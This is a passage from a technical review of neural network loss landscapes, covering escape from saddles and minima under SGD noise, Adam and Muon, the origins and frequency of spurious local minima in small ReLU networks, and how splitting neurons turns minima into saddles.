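For ¼y⁴ − ½y², the barrier height is ¼ and the curvature is 2 at the minima and −1 at the barrier top, so τ ≈ 4.44·exp(1/(4T)). The barrier top is an unstable point, where noise makes a run leave almost at once. The typical displacement of a run that starts there reaches ½ after a time of about ½ ln(1 + 1/(4T)).

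| Noise strength T | Time to leave the barrier top | Average time to cross from a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 660 |
| 0.025 | 1.2 | 98,000 |
| 0.0125 | 1.5 | 2.2 billion |

Halving the noise twice adds 0.6 time units at the top and multiplies the crossing time by more than three million.

The formula assumes that the noise has no memory and the same strength everywhere, that the optimiser has no momentum, that T is much smaller than ΔF, and that neither curvature is zero. *The Eyring-Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* (2008) credits Bovier and others with the first rigorous proof for any number of dimensions, with a relative error of order √T·|ln T|. In several dimensions, the run crosses at a saddle, whose shape affects how long the escape takes. *Kramers' law* (2011) compares a saddle with small upward curvatures to a broad mountain pass, which is quicker to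 cross. A small downward curvature makes crossing slower.

Guo and colleagues cite several analyses in which starting with strong noise and gradually reducing it, as in simulated annealing, still takes time exponential in the dimension to get close to a global minimum.

A flat spurious minimum can have an escape path with no barrier. In the one-neuron network, a dead neuron can move from (−c, 0) to a positive output weight while w stays negative and the loss stays at ½. From there, a small push that makes w positive lets it learn. Noise of constant strength can carry the weights along this path in a time of order c²/T instead of an exponential time. For c = 0.4 and T = 0.001, they typically drift that far in about 80 time units. But SGD does not supply this noise, because a dead neuron's gradient is zero on every example and therefore on every batch.

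### How the noise in SGD differs

SGD noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, so its strength depends on the weights and on the direction, and the dead neuron is an extreme case of this dependence.

Near a minimum, the noise tends to be stronger in directions with high curvature. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) cites a result of Xie and others that the covariance of SGD noise approximates the Hessian there. If the per-example noise variance along the escape direction equals its curvature H, then T = ηH/(2B) for batch size B, and the exponent in Kramers' law becomes 2BΔF/(ηH). With η/B = 0.01 and a barrier of 0.05, the exponential factor is about 22,000 for H = 1 and 148 for H = 2. SGD therefore leaves sharp minima much faster than flat ones with the same barrier. *Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization*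 (2026) uses the same framework to compare how well Adam and a variant called InvAdam escape sharp minima.

The noise also tends to shrink with the loss. Suppose T = sF, with s constant, so that the noise vanishes at zero loss. The ratio ΔF/T is then replaced by the integral of F′/(sF) from the minimum to the top, and the exponential factor becomes a power, (F_top/F_min)^(1/s). With s = 0.05, a barrier of 0.25 above a minimum at loss 0.5 gives a factor of about 3,300. The same barrier above a minimum at loss 0.1 gives about 76 billion, and a run at zero loss never leaves. Such noise makes high spurious minima easier to leave than good ones, as long as some of it points towards the barrier.

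Such calculations replace the discrete steps of SGD with a continuous process. In *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) object that such analyses often also need non-trivial assumptions about the weights' long-run distribution. They include in this criticism an analysis by Mori and others that derives a power-law escape rate.

### Noise that holds a run at a saddle

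Noise proportional to the distance from a saddle can keep a run there. Multiplying a distance by 1.5 in one step and by 0.5 in another leaves three quarters of it, even though the two factors average 1. Random multiplication like this shrinks the typical distance, and the shrinkage can outweigh the effect of the downhill slope, which moves the run away from the saddle.

Ziyin and colleagues give an example with a single weight w. The loss on each example is ½xw², where x is either 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average loss is −¼w², so w = 0 is a local maximum. With a learning rate of 0.8, gradient descent on the average loss multiplies w by 1.4 at each step and escapes. SGD with one example per step multiplies w by either 0.2 or 2.6. The geometric mean of these factors is about 0.72, so in a typical run w shrinks toward 0 and converges to the maximum. The average of w over all runs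 still grows by a factor of 1.4 per step, because w becomes very large in a few runs. Ziyin and colleagues confirmed the convergence in 2,000 simulated runs. When they added a term ¼w⁴ to the loss, which creates minima at w = ±0.71, no run settled at either minimum.

In general, the typical distance from the saddle shrinks when the average of ln|1 − ηx| is negative, which in this example happens for η between 0.5 and about 1.28. At η = 0.1 the factors are 0.9 and 1.2, whose product is above 1, so the run escapes. Larger batches also help it escape. At η = 0.8, averaging two examples per step makes the typical distance grow by only 0.5% per step, while averaging four makes it grow by 22%. With single examples, an extra kick would not help, because the typical distance would shrink again.

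Escape can be slow even with the best learning rate. If x is 1 or −1.1, the best learning rate up to 1 is about 0.045, and the distance from the saddle then typically takes about 880 steps to grow by a factor of e. Growing from 10⁻⁶ to 1 takes about 12,000 steps, while gradient descent on the average loss with a learning rate of 1 takes fewer than 300.

Ziyin and colleagues also found the effect in a tiny network with output w₂(w₁x)², trained on one input whose label is −1 or 2 with equal probability. With a learning rate of 0.001, the runs reached the lowest possible average loss, 2.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, all 1,000 runs converged to a saddle at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the loss is 2.5. The Hessian is zero at this saddle, so it is non-strict and the usual guarantees would not have applied even without the noise. The learning rate of 0.1 was also close to the limit of about 0.11, above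 which training diverged.

Chen and colleagues attribute this kind of attraction to two constraints described in the previous section. SGD keeps identical neurons identical and, with common activation functions, leaves neurons with zero weights unchanged. When neurons are nearly identical or their weights are nearly zero, both the gradient and the noise that could separate or revive them are small.

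Chen and colleagues' one-dimensional example is the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has curvature −μ at zero. If the noise is ζθ dW, then ln θ drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2 near zero. With μ = 1, a typical run moves away from zero at rate ½ when ζ = 1 and towards it at rate 1 when ζ = 2. The noise variance is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size, so high learning rates and small batches favour attraction to zero. In high dimensions, they prove only a sufficient condition for attraction, because the noise may outweigh the curvature in some directions but not in others.

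The same competition determines what a two-layer linear network learns. A direction in the data stays unlearned if its strength is below ηζ²/2, where ζ is now the size of the gradient noise. Lowering the learning rate can make such a direction learnable again, but the longer the run has spent at the high rate, the closer its weights are to zero and the longer they take to grow.

Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with GELU activations in place of ReLUs. After training, many layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons, while the effect of batch size was less regular. The loss and test accuracy levelled off after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but staying longer at that rate before lowering it to 0.01 further reduced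 the number of distinct neurons and improved final test accuracy. Being held near a simpler network can thus improve predictions on new data. The groups of similar neurons match the theory, but they do not prove that separating the neurons would have lowered the training loss.

These findings do not contradict the theorem for perturbed gradient descent, which assumes small steps, exact gradients between kicks, and kicks that do not shrink near the saddle. The attraction results apply when the noise fades as the run approaches the saddle and the learning rate is high enough for the noise to outweigh the downward curvature. Ziyin and colleagues note that their results also do not affect theorems for SGD with a learning rate that decreases to zero. They call their examples minimal and far from practice, and leave open whether large networks converge to saddles in this way.

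### Adam and Muon

Optimisers that rescale the gradient change how a run behaves near a saddle, with or without noise. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) compares gradient descent and Muon, without momentum, on the loss ½(1 − pq)². When p and q are both positive and pq is below 1, each Muon step increases both weights by the step size η, however small the gradient is. With η = 0.01, Muon reaches the solution in 99 steps from p = q = 0.01 and in 100 steps from p = q = 10⁻⁶. Under gradient flow, the time needed would keep growing as the starting weights shrink.

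Fixed steps create a different trap. If p and q have opposite signs, Muon moves them in opposite directions, so their sum stays constant until both are positive. From (−0.1, 0.15), a step of 0.2 leads to (0.1, −0.05), and the next step leads back. The run jumps over the narrow range where both weights are positive and oscillates across the saddle forever. With steps of 0.03, it lands in that range after four steps. Rhee and colleagues recommend smaller steps relative to the starting weights, or a much wider model, to avoid such traps. They support their account with calculations and experiments on matrix factorisation, but do not prove it.

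For single weights, Muon coincides with sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient and serves as a simple model of Adam. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) shows that sign descent leaves saddles faster than gradient flow in linear networks with diagonal weight matrices. If each effective weight is the product of two weights, one starting at 0 and the other at 0.01, the constant that governs the convergence rate is 0.01 for sign descent and 0.0001 for gradient flow. But *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) groups Adam with gradient descent among the methods that typically slow down near critical points, so the prediction that Adam also leaves saddles faster depends on modeling it as sign descent. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites another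 possible advantage of adaptive methods, which is that they make the gradient noise near critical points more equal across directions, and so closer to the kicks in perturbed gradient descent.

Jacobs and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a very small learning rate, SGD reached only 19% validation accuracy, and its final Hessian had more and stronger negative eigenvalues than Adam's. Adam reached 95% at a small learning rate. SGD reached 94% with a larger, tuned learning rate, so most of the gap came from steps that were too small for SGD.

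Adam does not always escape. In Ziyin and colleagues' single-weight example, with x equal to 1 or −1.1, Adam without momentum converged to the local maximum. AMSGrad, a variant meant to fix known convergence failures of Adam, converged there with or without momentum. Adam with momentum stayed away from the maximum but did not settle at a minimum.

With exact gradients, Muon avoids slowing down near saddles, but noise can bring the slowdown back. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, explain this by averaging over the noise. An exact gradient of 0.01 produces a full step. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 is added to this gradient, the sum is positive only slightly more often than negative, and the average step is just 0.008 of a full one. When the gradient is small compared with the noise, the average step is therefore roughly proportional to the gradient,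 as in gradient descent.

In experiments on reconstructing low-rank matrices, Muon learned all directions in parallel with full batches but learned the strongest first with small batches. A simplified theory predicts the same order but not the pronounced delays observed, possibly because it assumes equal noise in all directions. Smaller batches also led to representations of lower effective rank in vision and language models.

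## Where do spurious local minima come from, and how often do runs end in them?

Spurious local minima in small networks have a few known causes. The share of randomly started runs that end in one ranges from almost none to more than 90%, depending on the network's width, the function it has to learn and how training begins.

### Dead neurons and linear neurons

A small example network has one input, one hidden ReLU neuron and an output offset c, and outputs v·max(0, wx + b) + c. The training examples are x = 0, 1 and 2, with targets 0, 0 and 1. The function max(0, x − 1) fits them perfectly. The loss is the sum of squared errors divided by 6.

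If w = b = −1, the neuron's weighted sums on the three examples are −1, −2 and −3, so the neuron is dead and the output is the constant c. The best constant is the mean answer, ⅓, which gives a loss of 1/9. Small changes to w and b leave the neuron dead, so they can't bring the loss below 1/9, and this point is a spurious local minimum.

If w = b = 1, the sums are 1, 2 and 3. The neuron is now active on every example, so the output is a straight line. Such a neuron is usually called a linear neuron. With v = ½ and c = −⅔, the output is the least-squares line x/2 − 1/6, with a loss of 1/36. As on the V-shaped data, small changes only produce other straight lines, so this point is also a spurious local minimum.

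Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, prove that both traps can occur in networks of any depth with at least two neurons in each layer. If the activation functions have a sloping straight segment, then for every target that is not itself a straight line (or, with several inputs, a flat plane), there are spurious minima at which the network computes the best straight-line fit. If the activation in some layer has a flat segment, as the ReLU does, there are also spurious minima at which the network outputs the best constant. Leaky ReLUs have no flat segment, so networks that use them have the straight-line minima but not the best-constant ones.

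These points are easily shown to be local minima, but it is harder to show that better weights exist for every possible target. Christof and Kowalczyk use the universal approximation theorem, by which sufficiently wide networks can approximate any continuous function. It follows that even a narrow network can produce some output that correlates with whatever error the straight line leaves. One neuron per layer is enough to represent the line, so the other neurons can produce this output, and adding a small multiple of it lowers the loss.

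A whole layer rarely dies at once in a wide network, but every dead neuron reduces the network's capacity. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) shows that this creates local minima at a series of loss levels in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each of these minima consists of the best network with 0, 1, 2 or more neurons, plus enough dead neurons to reach the required width. If a perfect fit needs ten neurons, a ten-neuron network therefore has local minima at eleven or more loss levels, and all but the lowest are spurious.

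Jentzen and Riekert also prove an upper bound on the probability that training reaches the global minimum. SGD and Adam never move a neuron that starts out dead on the whole range of inputs. If the target is so complex that every extra neuron improves the best possible fit, a single dead neuron prevents training from reaching the global minimum. The probability of reaching it is then at most exp(−hp), where h is the number of hidden neurons and p is the probability that a neuron starts dead.

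For one input between 0 and 1, with w and b drawn from the same Gaussian centred on zero, p is 3/8, and a network with 20 neurons reaches the global minimum in at most 0.06% of runs. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, p is below 1 in 70,000, because b would have to outweigh all ten weights together. The bound on the share of runs that reach the global minimum then stays close to 100% unless the network has tens of thousands of neurons.

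A run that misses the global minimum may still reach nearly as low a loss, since 19 working neurons can fit almost as well as 20. Jentzen and Riekert note that their theorem does not rule out good local minima close to the optimum. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) extends the argument to deep ReLU networks, using dead neurons in the first hidden layer.

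### Two student neurons on one teacher neuron

Many experiments use a teacher-student setting, in which a teacher network produces the labels and a student network learns to match them. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, zero loss is possible, so any run that ends with a higher loss has failed to find a global minimum.

Suppose the teacher computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is |x|, and the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with answer 1. The student computes max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x). If w₁ and w₂ both start positive, both student neurons are inactive at x = −1. Gradient descent brings w₁ + w₂ to 1, so the two neurons together match one teacher neuron and neither matches the other. The student is then correct at x = 1 but outputs 0 at x = −1. Small changes to the weights do not activate either neuron there, so this is a spurious local minimum. The same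 happens in reverse if both weights start negative, while starts with opposite signs lead to a perfect fit, so half of all random starts fail.

Runs can also end in spurious local minima when no example is out of reach. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink and colleagues analyse a student and a teacher with two neurons each and no offsets, on infinitely many Gaussian inputs. They assume that the student's output weights instantly take their best values. If the teacher's output weights have opposite signs, some runs end with both student neurons aligned to the same teacher neuron. If the signs are the same, all their runs reach the global minimum.

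### Labels the network cannot fit

A one-input ReLU network with four hidden neurons and an output offset has 13 weights. Its outputs on 20 training examples form a list of 20 numbers, and small changes to the weights can move this list in at most 13 independent directions. At least seven other independent directions are at right angles to all of these. Suppose the labels equal the current outputs plus a multiple of one of those seven directions. The error then lies entirely in a direction in which small weight changes cannot move the outputs, so the gradient is zero.

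Christof proves in *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems* that if a network has fewer weights than there are label entries, every setting of the weights where the network is differentiable is a saddle point or a spurious minimum for uncountably many lists of labels. Other weights fit those labels better, and for some of the lists the loss at that setting is arbitrarily far above the lowest possible value. Penalizing large weights does not always prevent spurious minima, because some combinations of labels and penalty strength still produce them.

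The least-squares line in the three-example problem above has errors of the same kind. It misses the answers by ⅙, −⅓ and ⅙, and the vector of these errors is orthogonal to the vector of values that any straight line takes at the three inputs. But Christof's theorem applies to some labels for each setting of the weights, so it doesn't give an estimate of how often a run on a particular dataset will end at such a point.

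Random sampling can create minima too. The function ½x² − ½y² has a saddle at the origin, but adding a weak kink, 0.01|y|, turns it into a sharp local minimum. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) proves that finite samples can produce such kinks near strict saddles of the infinite-data loss in nonsmooth problems. The kinks weaken as the sample grows, but the probability that at least one such minimum exists stays above 0.136. These minima can be very shallow, and in the example a push of just over 0.01 along y escapes it.

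### A landscape with every stationary point known

In *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026) classify all the stationary points of the loss for networks with one input, one hidden layer and the activation function t³. The target is a sloping straight line, and the loss is the squared error integrated over an interval.

For the target y = x on the interval from −1 to 1, every spurious local minimum computes the same function, 1.4x³, with a loss of about 0.107. Some saddles also compute this function. At all these minima and saddles, each hidden neuron contributes a term cᵢx³, and the cᵢ add up to 1.4. The point is a local minimum if exactly one cᵢ is positive and the rest are negative, and a saddle if two or more are positive. With three neurons, for instance, the values 2, −0.3 and −0.3 give a minimum, while 1, 0.7 and −0.3 give a saddle.

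The effect of a small shift s explains why. Replacing cx³ with c(x + s)³ mainly adds a parabola, 3csx², and a straight line, 3cs²x. The function 1.4x³ is too flat near zero, so adding a rising line lowers the loss, but adding a parabola raises it. Two positive neurons can shift in opposite directions so that their parabolas cancel and their rising lines remain. A single positive neuron can only cancel its parabola against those of negative neurons, and the combined slope of their falling lines is then steeper than that of its rising line.

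In this family, you can't tell a saddle from a minimum by the loss or by the function the network computes. Every stationary point with positive loss is a saddle unless it is one of these minima. Zero loss requires at least three neurons whose weighted sums are zero at different inputs. With one or two neurons, the loss can approach zero, but only if the weights grow without limit.

### How often runs fail on Gaussian inputs

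The earliest examples of spurious minima also relied on specially chosen data. Auer et al. (1996) and Swirszcz et al. (2016) gave datasets on which even a single neuron has many spurious minima. With such data, the probability that a random start lands in a bad basin can become very high as the number of inputs grows. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for spurious minima under much more favourable conditions.

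The inputs are Gaussian and unlimited in number, so the loss is an exact average. The teacher adds up k ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The student adds up n ReLU neurons with output weights fixed at 1, so training changes only the input weights. There are no biases, so every neuron with nonzero weights is active on half of the inputs and can't be dead or linear.

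Safran and Shamir prove that spurious minima exist for every teacher width k from 6 to 20 when the student has the same width, and for k = 8 and k from 10 to 19 when the student has one extra neuron. The proof is computer-assisted and starts from points where gradient descent had stopped. The result also holds for nearly all randomly drawn teachers of these sizes if the input dimension is high enough.

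One experiment measured how often training ends in spurious local minima by running gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of widths up to 20 neurons. The percentages count only runs verified to have ended next to a spurious minimum.

| Teacher neurons | Student of equal width | One extra student neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
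| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | not tested |

With two or more extra neurons, no run ended in a spurious minimum at any size tested. One extra neuron helps a great deal when the teacher is small, but helps less as the teacher grows. Explaining why extra neurons help requires understanding how minima change when a network becomes wider.

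With fewer than six teacher neurons, every run seemed to reach the global minimum. That threshold doesn't hold in general, because *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that a related problem with only three student neurons has a spurious minimum.

The loss at these minima is fairly low. At equal width, it averages 0.025 for six neurons and 0.033 for twenty, or mean squared errors of about 2.4% and 1% of the variance of the teacher's output, respectively. Someone who did not know that zero loss was possible might accept such a result.

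All three failed runs with six neurons ended at the same minimum, apart from the order of the neurons. Five student neurons each nearly match a teacher neuron. The sixth points away from its own teacher neuron, with a weight of −0.60 where the teacher has 1. The other five lean towards that teacher neuron's direction, each with a weight of 0.31. Because max(0, x) equals max(0, −x) + x, a neuron that points the wrong way lacks only the linear term x, and the five leaning neurons together supply much of it. Turning the sixth neuron round would lower the loss only if the other five also stopped leaning, and small steps towards this do not lower it.

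Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) find in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* that the minima fall into families according to their number of misdirected neurons, and that each family has its own loss. They followed gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with 17 teacher and 17 student neurons. Of these runs, 13.1% reached the global minimum, 27.5% ended with one misdirected neuron, 29.1% with two, 18.9% with three and 7.6% with four. In total, 86.9% missed the global minimum, which is similar to the 89.7% failure rate Safran and Shamir reported for this size.

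With one extra student neuron, 59.3% of the runs succeeded, and with two, 99.6%. A second table in the same paper gives 64.2% and 77.5% for plain gradient descent, so it is more certain that extra neurons help than how much they help. At equal width, 13.2% of runs succeeded, and training the output weights as well made no difference. Huang and colleagues also prove that when there are many inputs and the learning rate is small enough, SGD on fresh examples follows the same path as gradient flow, so its noise does not help the run escape in this limit.

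### How the teacher changes the odds

Safran and Shamir's teacher neurons are all at right angles and all have the same output weight. Sandbrink and colleagues varied both the directions and the signs, and gave each neuron an offset that could also change during training. They compared three kinds of teacher:

- Maximally dissimilar teachers have input weight vectors that point in directions as different as possible. Half of the output weights are 1 and half are −1.
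- Standard teachers have Gaussian input weights, random output weights and no offsets.
- Minimally dissimilar teachers have input weight vectors within 22.5° of a common direction. Their output weights are all 1, and their offsets are evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5.

The student had the same width as the teacher and trained on 10,000 Gaussian inputs. Sandbrink and colleagues solved the gradient-flow equations numerically, then used a second-order optimiser to finish the descent. They counted a run as successful if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. This threshold lies in a wide gap between the losses of runs that matched the teacher and those of runs that did not, so its exact value hardly matters.

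The success rates for ReLU networks were as follows.

| Teacher neurons | Inputs | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 | 16 | 73% | 63% | 48% |

The success rate falls as the number of teacher neurons grows. It rises as the number of inputs goes from two to eight, then falls at 16, where only 1,000 of the 1,500 runs for each kind of teacher finished. With 16 teacher neurons and two inputs, about 300 of 1,500 runs finished for each kind, and between 1% and 10% of those succeeded. The slow runs that didn't finish may be harder cases, so the rates for these largest settings are unreliable.

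Dead neurons alone cannot explain the differences between teachers. Sandbrink and colleagues repeated the experiments with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose slope is never exactly zero. With four teacher neurons and two inputs, 80% of softplus runs succeeded on maximally dissimilar teachers but fewer than 10% on minimally dissimilar ones. With tanh, the rates were 82% and 38%.

Failures in the experiments differ in where the neurons' kinks end up. A neuron is out of bounds if its kink lies beyond all the training data, so that the neuron is either dead or linear on that data. In an interior minimum, every kink lies within the data, but the neurons are in the wrong places. Students of maximally dissimilar teachers had fewer out-of-bounds neurons than other students and ended in interior minima more often.

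To separate the effect of direction from that of sign, Sandbrink and colleagues trained students on teachers with widely spread directions and equal signs, and on teachers with similar directions and mixed signs. Both groups of students succeeded only slightly more often than those trained on the minimally dissimilar teachers, so an easy teacher needs variety in both direction and sign. Equal signs consistently drove many neurons out of bounds, while mixed signs led to more interior minima.

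This is consistent with the two-neuron analysis, where spurious minima appeared only with mixed signs. That analysis assumes unlimited Gaussian data, which has no outer edge for a kink to cross. On a finite dataset, however, two-neuron teachers with equal signs did slightly worse than those with mixed signs.

Some failed runs in these experiments may still have been moving slowly near a saddle rather than stuck at a local minimum, because the analysis included all saved runs without checking that they had converged.

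### Which starts lead to failure

The effect of the starting weights is clearest with a single neuron. Sandbrink and colleagues gave the teacher an output weight of 1 and started the student's at either 0.1 or −0.1, with an input weight vector of length 0.1 and no offset. None of the students that started at −0.1 succeeded, whatever their direction, because their neurons were balanced and the output weight could not change sign. Students that started at 0.1 succeeded more often the closer their direction was to the teacher's. Those that started too far from the teacher's direction turned further away from it, and their kinks moved out of the data.

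For larger networks, Sandbrink and colleagues measured the overlap between the student's starting weights and the teacher. To get the overlap of a student neuron with a teacher neuron, they multiplied the two output weights by the inner product of the two input weight vectors. They counted the overlap as zero if the output weights had opposite signs and the input vectors pointed in opposing directions, because the two differences do not cancel for a ReLU. The total overlap is the largest sum that any pairing of student and teacher neurons gives.

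They then tested whether the total overlap could predict the outcome for each of a given teacher's 50 students. It predicted success and out-of-bounds failure better than chance, but did no better than chance for interior minima.

Overlap is less useful for comparing different tasks. Its average tends to rise with the number of teacher neurons, even though success becomes rarer. The average shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, even though success at first becomes more common.

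The learning rates of the different weights also matter. Success rates rose when the output weights learned faster than usual and the hidden neurons' offsets learned more slowly, because fewer neurons went out of bounds. Speeding up the offsets had the opposite effect. Sandbrink and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that an output weight should have time to correct its sign before the neuron's kink moves outside the range of the data.

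For example, in the one-neuron network with output a·max(0, w), gradient flow conserves a² − 10w² instead of a² − w² if the output weight a learns ten times as fast as the input weight w. An output weight with the wrong sign can then cross zero if its magnitude is less than about 3.2 times w. A run from (−0.5, 0.3), which ends in a dead neuron when the learning rates are equal, now reaches the solution. For Gaussian starts, the share of successful runs rises from 37.5% to 45%. Runs that start with negative w, which are half of the total, still fail.

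Replacing gradient flow with Adam did not raise the success rates.

Real data has no known teacher, so overlap cannot serve as a practical warning. Before training, one can count the neurons that are dead or linear on the data. Dead neurons stay dead if the inputs to their layer do not change, but linear neurons may recover, depending on their output weights and the remaining error. No measured property of the initialization is known to predict interior minima, even in these experiments, where the teacher is known and the networks have at most about 20 hidden neurons.

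## Does widening a network turn its local minima into saddles?

Widening a network turns many of its local minima into saddles, but some remain minima, and the wider network can also have new ones. The clearest way to see this is to add a neuron without changing the network's output, then check whether the extra weights create a direction in which the loss decreases.

### Splitting a neuron

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output, and pick a hidden neuron with input weights w and output weight v. Neuron splitting replaces it with copies in two steps:

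1. Give every copy the same input weights w.
2. Divide the output weight among the copies. With two copies, one gets λv and the other (1 − λ)v, where the share λ can be any number.

If v is 2, a share of λ = 0.3 gives output weights of 0.6 and 1.4, and λ = 1.5 gives 3 and −1.

Both copies compute σ(w·x), where σ is the activation function, and their contributions add up to λvσ(w·x) + (1 − λ)vσ(w·x) = vσ(w·x). The network therefore computes the same function as before and has the same loss.

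The gradient also stays at zero if it was zero before. Let eₖ be the output minus the answer on example k, and let the loss be ½Σeₖ². The slope along an output weight is Σeₖσ(w·xₖ), the same for each copy as for the original neuron. The slope along a copy's input weights is the original slope multiplied by the copy's share. So a stationary point of the narrow network gives a stationary point of the wide one for every λ, and these points form a line of equal loss. With m copies, they form a flat set of m − 1 dimensions. Such a connected set of stationary points is also called a plateau.

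The idea comes from Fukumizu and Amari's *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999; journal version 2000). They proved that stationary points always extend to lines in this way and pointed out that the lines can slow training. They also found a condition under which part of a line consists of local minima.

### The inner Hessian

In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) extend this condition to any number of copies. They assume one hidden layer, one output and an activation function with continuous second derivatives.

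The second derivatives of the loss with respect to one neuron's input weights form a matrix with two parts:

Σ (vσ′(w·xₖ))² xₖxₖᵀ + H, where H = v Σ eₖσ″(w·xₖ) xₖxₖᵀ.

The first part comes from the first-order change in the output as w changes, and it never curves downward. The second part, H, is the inner Hessian, which comes from the curvature of the activation function and can have eigenvalues of either sign. H is positive definite if all its eigenvalues are positive, negative definite if all are negative, and indefinite if it has some of each.

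At a local minimum of the narrow network, H can have negative eigenvalues as long as the first part outweighs them. After splitting, the two copies can move in opposite directions so that the first part cancels, leaving nothing to outweigh the negative eigenvalues.

### Moving the copies apart

Suppose the narrow network is at a local minimum with nonzero loss. Split one neuron into two copies, then shift their input weights by (1 − λ)u and −λu, where u is a small vector. The first-order changes in the output are

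λv(1 − λ)σ′(w·x)(u·x) and −(1 − λ)vλσ′(w·x)(u·x),

which add up to zero. The second-order changes add up to ½λ(1 − λ)vσ″(w·x)(u·x)². Multiplying by the error on each example and summing gives the change in the loss:

½λ(1 − λ)uᵀHu,

plus smaller terms. The factor λ(1 − λ) is positive if λ lies between 0 and 1 and negative if λ lies outside that range. If H is positive definite, moving the copies apart therefore raises the loss for λ between 0 and 1 and lowers it for λ outside. If H is negative definite, the reverse holds. An indefinite H always leaves some direction u that lowers the loss.

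At λ = 0 or λ = 1 the formula gives zero, because one copy has no output weight. That copy is free to become useful. Ding and colleagues shift its input weights by a small u and give it a small output weight α, which changes the loss by

αΣeₖσ((w + u)·xₖ) + ½α²Σσ((w + u)·xₖ)².

If H is not zero, some arbitrarily small u makes the first sum nonzero, and a small α of the right sign then lowers the loss.

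| Inner Hessian of the split neuron | 0 < λ < 1 | λ = 0 or 1 | λ < 0 or λ > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive definite | local minimum | saddle | saddle |
| negative definite | saddle | saddle | local minimum |
| indefinite | saddle | saddle | saddle |

A proof that a point is a local minimum must show that no small change lowers the loss, including changes to the output weights and to other neurons. For a positive definite H, Ding and colleagues compare the two disturbed copies with a single neuron whose output weight is the sum of theirs and whose input weights are their weighted average. The narrow network was at a local minimum, so this single neuron cannot lower the loss. The copies differ from it only in how far their input weights are from the average, and that distance adds to the loss when both shares are positive.

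### An example with numbers

For example, in the cubic networks of the previous section, the best single-neuron fit to y = x was 1.4x³, with a loss of 0.107. Shifting that neuron to 1.4(x + 0.1)³ raises the loss to 0.170.

Now split the neuron into two equal copies and shift them in opposite directions. Their sum is

0.7(x + 0.1)³ + 0.7(x − 0.1)³ = 1.4x³ + 0.042x.

The two shifts add parabolas that cancel each other, and the loss falls to 0.099. With shares of 2 and −1, shifts of 0.1 and 0.2 also add parabolas that cancel, but the loss rises to 0.129.

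The inner Hessian here is negative along the neuron's offset but zero along its input weight, so it is not quite negative definite. The classification by Ibragimov and colleagues still agrees with the middle row of the table.

### The four theorems

Ding and colleagues state their classification in four theorems. The first three start from a local minimum of the narrow network with nonzero loss.

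- Theorem 1 extends the table to any number of copies. If H is positive definite, the split point is a minimum exactly when all shares are positive. If H is negative definite, it is a minimum exactly when one share is positive and all the others are negative. If H is indefinite, every split point is a saddle.
- Theorem 2 requires only that H is not zero. Every choice of shares that fits neither of these two patterns then gives a saddle. With two copies, this means only λ = 0 and λ = 1, but with three copies it also includes shares such as 1, 1 and −1.
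- Theorem 3 also allows H to be zero. If an arbitrarily small change to the neuron's input weights can make its output correlate with the remaining error, the plateau contains at least one saddle. If small changes leave its output on every training example the same, the whole plateau consists of local minima.
- Theorem 4 concerns saddles. Splitting a neuron at a saddle of the narrow network gives only saddles, because the copies can move together and reproduce any downhill move that the original neuron could make.

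Splitting a neuron at a spurious minimum can thus give a plateau that contains both minima and saddles, only saddles, or, in the exceptional case of Theorem 3, only minima. Some cases remain open. For example, Theorem 2 does not determine what happens when all shares are positive and H has both zero and positive eigenvalues.

### Several outputs, more layers and ReLUs

Splitting a neuron is more likely to create a saddle if the neuron feeds several neurons in the next layer, or several outputs. A second condition must then also hold for the split point to be a minimum, as Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021) show in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*.

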